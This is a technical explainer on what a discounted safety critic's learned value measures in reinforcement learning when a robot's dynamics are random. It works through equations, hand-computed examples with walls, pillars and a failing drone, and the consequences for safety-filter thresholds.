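# What a Discounted Safety Critic's Value Means When the Dynamics Are Random

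## The safety critic and the update that trains it

A safety critic is a function that takes the state of a machine, such as a robot or a car, and returns a number for how well a controller can keep that machine out of failure from then on. Engineers train safety critics by reinforcement learning, a family of methods that use recorded experience to improve a controller or an estimate of how well a controller will do. Most reinforcement learning adds up rewards over time, which suits safety badly because an hour of good driving doesn't make up for hitting a pedestrian. A safety critic's value instead depends on the worst moment of the future.

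The update rule for a discounted safety critic comes from control theory. Its derivation assumes either that the current state and action fully determine the next state, or that an opponent picks the most harmful disturbance. Training data often satisfy neither assumption, because wheels slip, loads shift and simulators add noise. Training can still use the rule on such data, but the critic then converges to a kind of average margin, which is easy to mistake for a probability of staying safe or a guarantee of safety.

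### A robot and a wall

The robot's state is the two numbers that affect what happens next, its distance from the wall in metres and its speed in metres per second. An action is what the controller chooses at each time step, which here lasts one second. The controller can brake, which takes 1 m/s off the speed, or coast, which leaves the speed unchanged. The robot then rolls for one second at the resulting speed. A policy is a rule that picks an action for every state.

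The safety margin g(s) is a signed number for each state, negative when the state counts as failure and zero or positive when it is acceptable. For the robot, it is the distance to the wall. If the simulator lets the bumper pass through the wall's surface, the distance becomes negative, so −1 means the bumper is one metre past the surface. At zero the bumper is touching the wall, which still counts as acceptable.

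Fisac's 2022 lecture *Safe Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes the failure set, which holds the states nobody wants to reach, from the unsafe set, which holds the states from which failure is unavoidable. At 2 metres from the wall and 3 m/s, the robot has not failed, and its margin is +2, but it is already in the unsafe set. Under full braking it rolls 2 metres in the first second and 1 metre in the next, so it stops a metre inside the wall. The safe set is everything outside the unsafe set, which means the states from which some policy avoids failure for ever.

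The minimum margin M is the lowest safety margin along one trajectory. The deterministic safety value of a state is the best minimum margin that any policy can achieve from there:

V(s) = max over policies of [ min over time t of g(s_t) ].

The sign of V(s) shows whether failure is avoidable. If V(s) is zero or more, some policy keeps every future margin at zero or more, and if it is negative, every policy fails at some point. The size of V(s) gives the room to spare, or the depth of the crash, in metres. For this robot, braking is always the best choice, and stopping from speed v takes v(v−1)/2 metres, so V is the distance minus v(v−1)/2. At 3 m/s, that gives +1 at 4 metres and −1 at 2 metres.

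### Why the plain recursion will not train

Few systems have a formula like that. The general method uses a recursion: the worst moment from here on is either now or later, so

V(s) = min{ g(s), max over a of V(next state) }.

Control theorists call this approach Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis, and they usually solve the equation on a grid over the state space. The computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021), in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, put the practical limit at about five continuous variables. Reinforcement learning can get past that limit by replacing the grid with a neural network trained on sampled transitions.

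A network's initial values are arbitrary, and the plain recursion does not correct them. Suppose the robot stands still, one metre from the wall. Its next state is the same state, so the recursion reduces to V = min{1, V}. The correct value, 1, satisfies this equation, but so does every number below 1. *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets* (Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) makes the same point for whole value functions. It clips the margin to lie between −L and L, and the recursion then leaves any constant value function below −L unchanged.

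The plain recursion is not a contraction. An update is a contraction if it always shrinks the largest gap between any two guesses by at least a fixed factor below 1. Repeating such an update brings every starting guess to the same answer. Under the plain recursion, a guess of −50 and a guess of −60 stay 10 apart forever. Grid solvers avoid this problem by starting from V = g, the one initialisation that Akametalu and colleagues prescribe for the recursion, but that helps little when a network's weights determine the starting values.

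### The discounted equation

Akametalu and colleagues restored contraction by discounting, which means giving events less weight the further off they lie. Discounting the margin directly would go wrong. If the robot stands 3 metres from the wall for ever, multiplying its margin by an ever smaller factor sends it towards zero, and the minimum over time becomes zero, as if the robot were about to touch the wall. They therefore subtract L first, so that every term is zero or negative, discount that, take the minimum over time, and add L back. In this form a distant danger fades towards the harmless ceiling L. In discrete time, with a discount factor γ below 1, their recursion works out to

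Z(s) = min{ g(s), (1−γ)L + γ max over a of Z(next state) }.

A year later Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, carried the idea over to reinforcement learning. The equation that the field now credits to them is the discounted safety Bellman equation:

V(s) = (1−γ)g(s) + γ min{ g(s), max over a of V(next state) }.

The right-hand side of the 2019 update equals min{ g(s), (1−γ)g(s) + γ max over a of V(next state) }, which is the 2018 recursion with the present margin g(s) in place of the ceiling L. Because g(s) never exceeds L, the 2019 value never exceeds the 2018 value at the same γ, and both are at least as large as the exact value.

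The update is a contraction, which can be shown by comparing two guesses for V. The term (1−γ)g(s) is the same for both, so it cancels. Taking a maximum over actions cannot widen the gap between them, and neither can taking a minimum with the same g(s). Multiplying by γ then shrinks the remaining gap. For the stationary robot, the equation becomes V = (1−γ) + γ min{1, V}, and now only V = 1 solves it. Convergence is slower when γ is closer to 1. Reducing an error tenfold takes about 22 sweeps over the states at γ = 0.9 and about 230 at γ = 0.99. *λ-Reachability*, a 2026 paper on humanoid robots, and 2026 work on emergency collision avoidance still use this equation. Both rely on the contraction argument and on the fact that the exact value is recovered as γ approaches 1.

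### The robot's values, worked by hand

Under full braking, the robot at 2 metres and 3 m/s passes through distances of 2, 0, −1 and −1 metres. With γ = 0.9, the calculation starts from the last distance and works backwards.

- Stopped at −1 metre, the value is −1. One step earlier, at −1 metre and 1 m/s, it is also −1.
- At 0 metres and 2 m/s, it is 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × min{0, −1} = −0.9.
- At 2 metres and 3 m/s, it is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × min{2, −0.9} = −0.61.

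The exact value is −1. Discounting makes the crash look less severe, but the sign is still correct. With L set to 10 metres, the 2018 recursion gives +1 for the same state. The same backward calculation gives the rest of this table, in metres.

| Distance and speed | Margin now | Exact value | Discounted, γ = 0.9 | Discounted, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m, 3 m/s | 4 | 1 | 1.39 | 1.04 |
| 2 m, 3 m/s | 2 | −1 | −0.61 | −0.96 |
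| 5 m, 4 m/s | 5 | −1 | −0.05 | −0.90 |
| 9 m, 5 m/s | 9 | −1 | 0.86 | −0.80 |

The last row is the most worrying. At 9 metres and 5 m/s, the robot needs 10 metres to stop, so a collision is certain, but the discounted value at γ = 0.9 is still well above zero. The discount lets the large current margin outweigh a crash four steps away. Neither noise nor a badly fitted network contributes to this.

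Akametalu and colleagues acknowledge that no single level of their discounted value marks out the unsafe set exactly. States with a value at or below zero are certainly unsafe, but some with a value above zero may be too. The researchers show that if the closest approach always comes within some known time, a raised threshold catches every unsafe state but also flags some safe ones. In their test on a simple system with position and velocity, they took that time to be 2, and the formula puts the raised threshold at 18% of L for a discount rate of 0.1 and 33% for a rate of 0.2. Hsu and colleagues later built a discounted equation for a different task, reaching a goal without failing on the way. Its errors all fall on the cautious side, and they note that the safety-only equation has no such guarantee. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026)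 argues that some earlier discounted versions gained contraction by changing what the value means, and proposes an operator meant to keep the zero level where the exact theory puts it.

### γ as a chance of carrying on

Hsu and colleagues interpret γ as the probability that an episode continues, as does *λ-Reachability* (2026). After each step the episode ends with probability 1−γ, in which case only the present margin counts. For the robot at 4 metres and 3 m/s, the lowest margin is 4 if the episode ends at once (probability 0.1), 2 if it ends one step later (0.09) and 1 if it lasts longer (0.81). The average is 0.4 + 0.18 + 0.81 = 1.39, exactly the value in the table.

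The continuation reading is not exact for every trajectory. Suppose a robot passes a pillar with 1 metre to spare, crosses open floor with 3 metres to spare, and then ends up 1 metre inside a wall and stays there. At γ = 0.9, the average minimum margin under random stopping is 0.1 × 1 + 0.09 × 1 + 0.81 × (−1) = −0.62. The discounted equation gives −0.6 for the open floor and 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × min{1, −0.6} = −0.44 at the pillar. Its value is higher because the equation compares the present margin with an average already taken over later stopping times. That average counts the full 3 metres of open floor, even though the pillar has already capped the minimum at 1. The reading is exact when the margin never rises along the way, as with the braking robot. Otherwise, the equation's value can be higher than the true average.

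### Learning from samples

To learn from data, a critic usually scores pairs of state and action. Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, records one transition at a time: the state s, the action a and the next state s'. From these it computes a target,

y = (1−γ)g(s) + γ min{ g(s), max over a' of Q(s',a') },

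and moves Q(s,a) a small fraction of the way towards y. Akametalu and colleagues had sketched a sampled update of this kind in 2018 and left it for later study. The 2019 paper tested Q-learning against analytic and numerical solutions, and went on to learn safe sets and control policies for simulated systems with up to 18 state dimensions. For comparison, a grid with 161 points along each axis, the resolution Akametalu and colleagues used for two dimensions, would need more than 10³⁹ points in 18.

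Randomness can enter this formula only through s'. In the version of the update that Hsu and colleagues restate, the dynamics are deterministic, so the same state and action always yield the same s'. On a wet floor, they can yield different next states. Suppose the robot brakes at 4 metres and 3 m/s. If the brakes grip, it arrives at 2 metres and 2 m/s, and the target, using the settled dry-floor values at γ = 0.9, is 1.39. If they slip, it arrives at 1 metre, still moving at 3 m/s, and the target is −1.05. The update treats both outcomes the same way, moving Q(s,a) a little towards whichever target occurs, and over many repetitions Q(s,a) settles on a blend of the two.

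Recent papers write the randomness into the equation. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits the discount to the 2019 paper and gives the equation in a form "under stochastic dynamics", with the next state drawn from a probability distribution that depends on the state, the action and a disturbance. The change in notation is small, but the sign of V no longer shows whether a policy will fail from a given state, because some runs from that state may fail and others not.

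### The number in use

A safety critic is mainly used in a safety filter, a rule that replaces a proposed action with a fallback action when the critic's value is too low. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* describes filters as a common practical addition to a learned policy, both during training and after deployment. In the simplest version, the task policy proposes an action a, and the filter allows it if Q(s,a) is at or above a threshold. Otherwise, the filter replaces a with the action that has the highest Q. Much of the filter's appeal is that it can be used with any task policy.

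Whether the filter brakes in time then depends on its threshold. Suppose the robot is 14 metres from the wall, moving at 5 m/s, and its task policy selects coasting. After one second of coasting it is 9 metres away at the same speed, which is the state in the last row of the table, where a crash is unavoidable. At γ = 0.9 the critic's value for coasting is 2.17, so a filter with its threshold at zero allows it. At γ = 0.99 the value is −0.65, and the filter brakes in time. An engineer who knows that the value is a discounted margin in metres can see the problem and raise either γ or the threshold.

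When the dynamics are random, the engineer first needs to know what the critic's value measures, and people read it in three ways. Some read it as an average margin, meaning the closest the system comes to failure in a run, averaged over many runs. Others read it as the probability that a run stays free of failure. That is exactly true of a differently defined critic in *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (2026), whose discounted value is the probability of no violation before a random stop. Still others read it as a worst case, the margin that the controller can secure whatever the disturbances do. The 2018 formulation computes this margin, apart from the effect of its discount, when an opponent chooses the disturbances.

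A threshold of 0.1 means something different under each interpretation. If the value is a worst-case margin, the robot must keep at least ten centimetres of clearance under every disturbance in the allowed set. If it is a probability of survival, the threshold permits actions that end in failure nine times out of ten. If it is an average margin, the threshold permits a robot to stop a metre short of the wall in nine runs and go eight metres past it in the tenth.

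## Working out what the update estimates under noise

Which of these readings is right depends on the number at which the sampled update stops moving. The calculation is simplest for a fixed policy, where the critic scores a controller without also trying to improve it. The target is then the Q-learning target with V(s') in place of the best next Q-value, where s' is the random next state. Some targets pull V(s) up and others pull it down, and the pulls balance only when V(s) equals the average target:

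V(s) = (1−γ)g(s) + γ E[ min{ g(s), V(s') } ].

Here E[·] is the average over next states. The solution of this equation is the learned safety value, which the sampled update would converge to without network error. The average is outside the minimum because the program takes the minimum for each sampled transition before averaging.

The contraction argument for the noiseless equation carries over, because averaging two estimates over the same next states cannot widen the gap between them. The equation therefore has exactly one solution for γ below 1. A table of values converges to it if every state keeps receiving updates and the step sizes shrink so that their sum is infinite but the sum of their squares is finite. Training a neural network on squared error pushes its output toward the same value, because the mean of a set of noisy targets is the constant that minimizes squared error. The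 average also covers any randomness in the policy.

The braking robot on the wet floor, at 4 metres and 3 m/s, had a target of 1.39 when the brakes gripped and −1.05 when they slipped. If they slip one time in ten and the floor is dry afterwards, the learned value is 0.9 × 1.39 − 0.1 × 1.05 = 1.15. This equals the robot's minimum margin averaged over slips and random stopping times, so the learned value can correctly be called the "expected discounted minimum margin" here, though not in many other systems.

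### Where the name goes wrong

Suppose a robot passes a pillar with 0.2 metres to spare, then crosses open floor with 1 metre to spare. It then hits a wet patch and stops either 1 metre short of a wall, with probability 0.6, or 1 metre inside it, with probability 0.4. We leave out the discount to isolate the effect of the noise, and work backwards.

- At the end of the run, the value is +1 or −1.
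- On the open floor, it is 0.6 × min{1, 1} + 0.4 × min{1, −1} = 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2.
- At the pillar, it is min{0.2, 0.2} = 0.2.

The minimum margin over a whole run is 0.2 in the good runs, where the pillar was the tightest point, and −1 in the bad runs. Its expected value is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × (−1) = −0.28. The learned value is 0.48 higher and has the opposite sign.

All of the error comes from the good runs. As in the earlier pillar example, the open floor's average includes each good run at a full metre, although the pillar has already capped it at 0.2. Because the critic combines the two outcomes into one average, the update at the pillar can't cap the good outcome separately. The overestimate is 0.6 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.48.

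If the open floor is removed and the wet patch comes straight after the pillar, the update samples +1 and −1 and caps each at 0.2 before averaging. The learned value is −0.28, which is correct. The sampled update therefore handles randomness in the next step correctly, but it mishandles randomness further ahead because those outcomes have already been averaged when it applies the cap.

### Three values in a fixed order

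There is a third candidate, which puts the average inside the minimum. For comparison, write μ(s) for the expected minimum margin and W(s) for this third value:

μ(s) = (1−γ)g(s) + γ E[ min{ g(s), M' } ]

V(s) = (1−γ)g(s) + γ E[ min{ g(s), V(s') } ]

W(s) = (1−γ)g(s) + γ min{ g(s), E[W(s')] }

M' is the minimum margin of the rest of the run, from s' until the random stop. It is a random number, whereas V(s') and W(s') are fixed numbers for each s'. For every state and every γ below 1,

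μ(s) ≤ V(s) ≤ W(s) ≤ g(s).

The last inequality holds because neither term of W's equation can exceed its share of g(s). So a state already in failure gets a negative value under all three definitions.

The other two inequalities rely on Jensen's inequality and monotonicity. For a fixed g, the function min{g, x} rises with x until x reaches g and is then flat, so it is concave. By Jensen's inequality, the average of min{g, x} is therefore never more than min{g, the average of x}. Monotonicity means that if one guess is at least as high as another in every state, it remains so after both are updated.

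1. Fix the next state s'. By Jensen's inequality, E[min{g(s), M'}] is at most min{g(s), E[M']}, which is min{g(s), μ(s')}.
2. Average over s'. This gives μ(s) ≤ (1−γ)g(s) + γ E[min{g(s), μ(s')}]. The right-hand side is what the sampled update produces, on average, when μ is the starting guess. So one sweep over all the states never lowers μ.
3. By monotonicity, the next sweep cannot lower the result either, nor can any later one. The sweeps can only climb, and because the update is a contraction they converge to V. Hence μ ≤ V.
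4. Apply Jensen's inequality to V in the same way. The average of min{g(s), V(s')} is at most min{g(s), E[V(s')]}, so one sweep of W's equation never lowers V. Repeated sweeps climb from V to W, and hence V ≤ W.

The order can also be explained by imagining a person who watches a run and picks one moment, whose margin becomes the run's score. The person wants the lowest score possible, and if the run ends before they pick, the last margin is the score. If they can choose after the run is over, they always pick the true minimum, and their average score is μ. If they must choose during the run, but can see the next state before deciding whether to stop at the present one, the lowest average they can get is V. If they can't see the next state, it is W. More information can only lower the best average, so μ ≤ V ≤ W. The learned safety value is therefore exactly the lowest average margin that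 an observer who sees one state ahead can achieve.

The three values all differ for a drifting robot. Its clearance from a wall starts at 0.5 metres and changes by 0.1 each second, up or down with equal probability, until it reaches +1 or −1 and the run ends. There is no discount. Every stopping rule without foresight gives 0.5 on average, so W is 0.5. One step of foresight lowers that average by 0.1, so V is 0.4. The expected minimum margin is about −0.16, because a quarter of the runs drift all the way to −1 and many others go some way into the wall before they recover.

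How large can the error be? At a single step, given the next state, Jensen's inequality gives away

E[(M' − g)⁺] − (E[M'] − g)⁺,

where x⁺ means x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. If all margins lie between −L and L, this is at most L/2. The worst case is a present margin of zero followed by a fair coin toss between −L and L. Over many steps the errors can add up to more than that. For the drifting robot, L is 1 and the total gap between V and μ is 0.56.

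### The discount opens a gap by itself

The random stop is also a source of noise, so the proof above covers it. This noise is also why the pillar example in the deterministic case gave −0.44 when the true average was −0.62.

The smallest example has deterministic dynamics, γ = 0.5, and margins of 1, then 2, then 0 forever. Working backwards, the last state's value is 0, the middle state's is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × min{2, 0} = 1, and the first state's is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × min{1, 1} = 1. Under random stopping, the run ends at the first state with probability 0.5 and at the second with probability 0.25, and the minimum margin is 1 in both cases. Otherwise the run reaches the last state, and the minimum is 0. The average minimum is therefore 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75, while the learned value is 1.

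Moving γ towards 1 closes this gap but does not reduce the gap caused by random dynamics, since the pillar and the wet patch gave 0.2 against −0.28 with no discount. The table gives all three values in metres for each case so far.

| Margins along the run | γ | Expected minimum margin μ | Learned value V | Average inside the minimum W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, then 1, then +1 or −1 | 1 | −0.28 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
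| 0.2, then +1 or −1 | 1 | −0.28 | −0.28 | 0.20 |
| Random drift from 0.5 | 1 | −0.16 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 1, then 2, then 0 for ever | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Braking from 4 m at 3 m/s, one slip in ten | 0.9 | 1.15 | 1.15 | 1.15 |

### Which form recent papers write

The sampled update leads to V, but papers often write down a different equation. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, from October 2026, puts the average inside the minimum in both its general safety equation and the operator it analyses. Its equations also include an opponent who chooses a disturbance, but when the policy and opponent are fixed, they reduce to the equation for W. The paper proves that the operator is a contraction, so W exists and is unique.

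Its convergence proof then assumes that the sampled target equals the operator's output on average. The ordinary one-sample target violates this assumption, since in the second row of the table it averages −0.28 where the operator gives 0.20. An algorithm that passes one sampled next state through the minimum would therefore converge to V, while the theorem describes W.

It is possible to learn W from samples by storing a different quantity. Let q(s,a) be the average value of the next state, before the minimum at s. Its target is

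(1−γ)g(s') + γ min{ g(s'), max over a' of q(s',a') }.

The minimum now compares the next state's margin with a value that is already an average, and the result enters the average for q(s,a) without any further nonlinear operation. Two programs that differ only in where they apply the minimum will therefore learn different values from the same data. The line of code that computes the target shows which value a critic learns.

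The same paper trains two critics together. One estimates the safety value of the current policy. The other, the joint critic, estimates task reward capped by the safety value, so that a policy cannot collect reward by heading into danger. The safety critic learns faster than the joint critic, so the cap has time to settle before the policy changes. The paper uses optimal stopping theory to interpret the joint value as the lowest average score over all stopping rules, where the score is the reward collected up to the stop plus a final term made mostly of the safety value.

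The paper describes the states with a non-negative safety value, as γ approaches 1, as those from which the policy keeps the system safe. This is true when the state, action and disturbance fully determine the next state. With random transitions it can fail badly, as in the second row of the table, where W is 0.20 and four runs in ten end inside the wall. The paper's proof that trajectories stay safe with probability one also assumes that the safety critic gives a value below some fixed negative number to any action that could leave the safe set under some disturbance. But if an action leads to a margin of −1 one time in a hundred and +1 otherwise, its average margin is 0.98, and the assumption fails.

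The experiments do not show which value the critic learned. One solves the equations exactly, on a grid of 60,379 states, for a point mass that must stay between two walls. Its dynamics are deterministic, so V and W are the same. The others train neural networks on 11 simulated walking, running and balancing tasks while an opponent pushes the body. Over 1,500 test episodes per task, the highest average was 0.03 time steps in violation per episode. This is good evidence about the controller, but it does not show what the critic's output measures.

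*λ-Reachability* writes the discounted equation for deterministic dynamics and describes training its one-step baseline on one sampled transition at a time, which would lead to V if the transitions were random. Its own method uses longer targets. It records the margins over a random number of steps, takes the worst of those margins and the critic's estimate at the last step, and only then averages. (The paper reverses the signs, so positive means unsafe.) With a longer stretch, more of the run's margins enter the minimum directly instead of through the critic's estimate. For the pillar, the open floor and the wet patch, a two-step target already gives −0.28. With the paper's setting of λ = 0.99, which makes the average stretch 100 steps, the value at the pillar would be about −0.275 if every target included the critic's estimate. The method actually drops that estimate from some targets at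 random to obtain a contraction.

*λ-Reachability* favors long targets for speed and to limit how errors spread from one estimate to the next. They also narrow the gap between V and μ, which is another reason to use them. At the extreme, an engineer can run the policy to the end many times, record each run's minimum margin, and fit the critic to those minimums. For a fixed policy, this estimates μ directly because the mean minimizes squared error. The paper uses a version of this method only as a benchmark, because it needs complete runs and a finite run may not show what would have happened later.

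### Adding the running minimum to the state

A critic that learns from single transitions can also estimate μ exactly, if it has one more input. Let z be the lowest margin so far in the run, and let v(s,z) be the average of the final minimum margin given the present state and z. On reaching s, the running minimum becomes z' = min{z, g(s)}. With probability 1−γ the run ends there and z' is the result. Otherwise it goes on from s' with z' as its record. So

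v(s,z) = (1−γ)z' + γ E[ v(s',z') ].

The minimum is now inside the update of z, where it compares two actual margins. It no longer comes between the average and the next value, so Jensen's inequality no longer applies. The result is an ordinary Bellman equation with reward (1−γ)z' at each step, which standard reinforcement learning algorithms can solve. Starting z at L, the highest possible margin, gives v(s,L) = μ(s).

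At the pillar, z drops to 0.2 and stays there across the open floor. The good runs end with 0.2 and the bad ones with −1, so v is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × (−1) = −0.28. In the example with margins 1, 2 and 0, the running minimum is 1, then 1, then 0 from there on, so the value is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.75.

*To the Max* (Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt, 2024) works out this repair for the mirror-image problem, in which an agent tries to maximise the highest reward in an episode. An earlier recursion for that problem, from 2020, takes the larger of the present reward and the discounted next value, and then averages. This is the safety update with the signs reversed, and by Jensen's inequality it gives a lower bound on the expected maximum. With minimum margins, the update instead gives an upper bound on the expected minimum, so the error overstates safety. Veviurko and colleagues make the same objection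 to the 2019 safety equation and Hsu and colleagues' version, saying that these methods apply only to deterministic environments and policies. This is a little too strong, since the update still converges on noisy data, but its result can't be read as the expected extreme.

Their example shows that the error can reverse a choice between policies. Every run first earns a reward of 6. One policy then earns 12 or 0 with equal probability, and the other earns 9 or 7. The average of the highest reward is 9 for the first policy and 8 for the second, but the earlier recursion gives 6 and 8, which reverses the ranking. Subtracting each reward from 10 turns this into a safety problem in which the results are margins. A robot passes a pillar with 4 metres to spare and reaches open floor with 10 metres to spare. From there a risky route ends at a margin of −2 or 10, and a careful route ends at 1 or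 3. The expected minimum margin is 1 for the risky route and 2 for the careful one, but the learned values at the pillar are 4 and 2. The critic therefore ranks the risky route higher, even though it crashes half the time and the careful route never does.

The example also shows why the policy, like the critic, needs the extra variable z. For a robot that starts on the open floor, the risky route has the better expected minimum margin, 4 against 2. For a robot that has already passed the pillar, the 10 at the end of the good run counts as only 4, so the careful route is better. The present state is the same in both cases, so a policy whose only input is the state must choose the wrong route in one of them. If the policy is fixed and the critic only evaluates it, only the critic needs z.

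Veviurko and colleagues call their extra variable y and define the value as the average of the larger of y and the discounted maximum still to come. They prove that the recursion is a contraction and that its solution is the true expected maximum. Unlike the discount in safety critics, theirs shrinks a reward more the later it arrives, so they divide y by γ at every step to keep the comparison fair. With γ = 0.995, their setting for one of the algorithms, an early reward's y would grow about 150-fold over an episode of 1,000 steps. In the safety version, z always stays between −L and L because random stopping does not rescale the margins. The idea is older than both versions, and Veviurko and colleagues credit it to work on stochastic optimal control with a running maximum cost. *CVaR-based Safety Analysis in the Infinite Time Horizon Setting* (2021) likewise does dynamic programming on pairs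 of a state and an extra variable, and recovers the original problem by starting that variable at zero.

Tracking the record seems to require only a small change to a neural network, since Veviurko and colleagues add a single input to each network and store y with every transition. The networks then have to learn values for combinations of state and record, including states the robot reaches after a near miss and states it reaches after a comfortable run. The training data need not contain every combination, because the rule for updating z is known and a program can replay one recorded transition with many values of z. On a grid, tracking the record takes much more memory, since 161 points for z make the table 161 times as large.

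Once a run has gone 5 metres into a wall, avoiding a later crash 3 metres deep does not change the run's minimum margin, so maximising the expected minimum margin does not reward avoiding it. Ending each training run at its first failure removes this problem.

Veviurko and colleagues tested their version on simulated goal-reaching tasks with two standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms, TD3 and PPO. Their most direct test of noise used a maze in which a random action sometimes replaced the one the policy chose. TD3 with the extra variable solved the maze, while TD3 with the earlier recursion was highly inconsistent. Since the algorithm was otherwise the same, this is fair evidence that the position of the average matters in practice. But they used only one maze, with a reward chosen because the maximum-reward approach had already beaten ordinary training on it without noise. They measured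 how often the ball reached the goal and did not check the learned values against measured maxima.

The remaining experiments compare maximum rewards with ordinary summed rewards. In the mazes without noise, the maximum-reward versions worked at every spacing of the intermediate rewards tested, while ordinary training tended to settle short of the goal when the rewards were far apart. On two simulated tasks, in which a robot arm pushes or slides a puck to a target, TD3 with maximum rewards learned both and ordinary TD3 learned neither. The researchers attribute these gains to how a maximum passes information back from the goal, which is a separate matter from noise.

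A critic that learns the whole distribution of the minimum margin is another way to avoid condensing the future into one average.

### When the gap vanishes

None of this is necessary if V already equals μ. The two are equal if, at every state the policy reaches, the next state determines whether the minimum margin over the rest of the run will be at most or at least the present margin. In either case, min{g, x} is linear in x over the possible values, so Jensen's inequality holds with equality.

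Without a discount, the condition holds if the dynamics and the policy are deterministic, because the rest of the run then has only one possible minimum. It also holds without a discount if the only random event is the last one before the run ends, as when the wet patch comes straight after the pillar, because the sampled update handles that event exactly. The third case is a margin that never rises along a run, which already made the random-stopping reading exact without noise. V and W then both equal μ for any amount of noise.

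A robot that brakes for a wall is in that last situation, which is why its value could still be interpreted correctly when the brakes slipped. A car overtaking a line of cyclists is in a different situation, because its margin shrinks as it draws level with each cyclist and then recovers. When the car is beside the first cyclist and the road ahead is uncertain, the critic's value can count good outcomes at more than the car's current clearance.

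## Comparing average, probability and worst case on small examples

Even if V equals μ, so that the critic outputs exactly the expected minimum margin, an engineer still has to decide whether it is sensible to act on an average margin. Two examples, small enough to work by hand, show how much the average can differ from the survival probability and the worst-case value.

### One decision, three actions

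A robot is in a state with margin 10 and can take one of three actions. After any of them, the margin changes once, on the next step, and then stays constant.

- Action A leads to a margin of +10 with probability 0.1 and −1 with probability 0.9.
- Action B leads to +0.02 for certain.
- Action C leads to +0.05 with probability 0.99 and −10 with probability 0.01.

The margin never rises here, so the learned value equals the expected minimum margin at every γ, and the results below are not caused by an error in the update. Without a discount, A's average is 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.1, and C's is 0.99 × 0.05 − 0.01 × 10 = −0.0505. With a discount, the present margin of 10 gets weight 1−γ, so at γ = 0.99 A's value is 0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.199.

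| Action | Expected minimum margin, no discount | Learned value, γ = 0.99 | Survival probability | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.199 | 0.10 | −1 |
| B | 0.02 | 0.120 | 1 | 0.02 |
| C | −0.0505 | 0.050 | 0.99 | −10 |

A has the highest average value, although it fails nine times in ten. C has a negative average value, although it survives 99 times in 100. Suppose a safety filter uses these averages with a threshold of zero and γ very close to 1. If the task policy proposes C, the filter replaces it with A, which raises the chance of failure from 1% to 90%.

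At γ = 0.99 the same filter allows all three actions, because the present margin adds 0.1 to each action's value. C's value is negative only when γ is above 0.995.

The average ranks A first because one run in ten ends with 10 metres to spare, which outweighs the crashes in the other nine. Taking severity into account would favour C. Its failures are ten times deeper than A's, but they are so much rarer that the average depth of failure, counting safe runs as zero, is only 0.1 for C and 0.9 for A.

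A positive value V guarantees that the probability of surviving until the random stop is at least V/L, where L is the largest possible margin, though this is a weak bound. The observer from the previous section, whose lowest possible average is V, could wait for the first failure and pick it, or take the last margin if no failure comes. Every failed run then scores below zero and every surviving run scores at most L, so V cannot exceed L times the probability of survival. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives a similar certified bound for tasks where a system must reach a goal without failing, also by dividing a value by a constant.

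For action A with γ = 0.99 and L = 10, the bound is about 2%, while the true figure is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1 = 10.9%. A critic would have to output 9.9 for this bound to certify 99% survival, but action B never fails and scores only 0.12.

### A constant hazard

The second example is a system that can fail without warning, such as a hovering drone whose motor can cut out. Its margin is +1 until it fails and −1 from then on. At each step, it fails with probability ε = 0.01.

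No value can exceed 1, so the minimum in the update has no effect at the healthy state, and the equation for the learned value is

V = (1−γ) + γ[(1−ε)V − ε].

Moving the V terms to one side gives

V = ((1−γ) − γε) / (1 − γ(1−ε)).

At γ = 0.95, this is (0.05 − 0.0095) / (1 − 0.9405) = 0.0405 / 0.0595 = 0.68. The same calculation gives the other rows of the table.

| γ | Learned value | Survives until the random stop | Survives 100 steps | Survives for ever |
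|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.68 | 84% | 37% | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.005 | 50% | 37% | 0 |
| 0.999 | −0.82 | 9% | 37% | 0 |

Every row describes the same drone, so its chance of lasting 100 steps is always 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, and its worst-case value is −1. Only the learned value changes with the discount, from comfortably safe to nearly as bad as a crash.

At each step, the probability that the run stops at random is 1−γ, and the probability that it continues but the motor fails is γε. V is positive when the random stop is more likely than the failure, which means ε is below (1−γ)/γ. This limit is 5.3% per step at γ = 0.95, 1.01% at 0.99 and 0.1% at 0.999. Since the margin is either +1 or −1, V also equals 2p − 1, where p is the probability of surviving until the random stop. V > 0 therefore means only that p is above one half.

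The learned value even depends on the logging rate. If the engineer halves the time step and leaves γ at 0.99, the chance of a motor failure per step falls to about 0.5%, and the learned value rises from 0.005 to 0.34. The drone is no safer per second, and the value rises only because the critic's horizon is half as long in seconds.

For deterministic systems, the standard advice is to raise γ towards 1, and this is common practice. The one-step baseline in *λ-Reachability* raises γ from 0.9 to 0.99 during training. On the drone, that schedule would lower the value from 0.83 to 0.005. As γ approaches 1, the value tends to −1 for any hazard above zero, even one in a billion. The safe set in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* relies on the sign of the value in this limit, so it is empty if every state carries some small risk of a permanent failure this deep.

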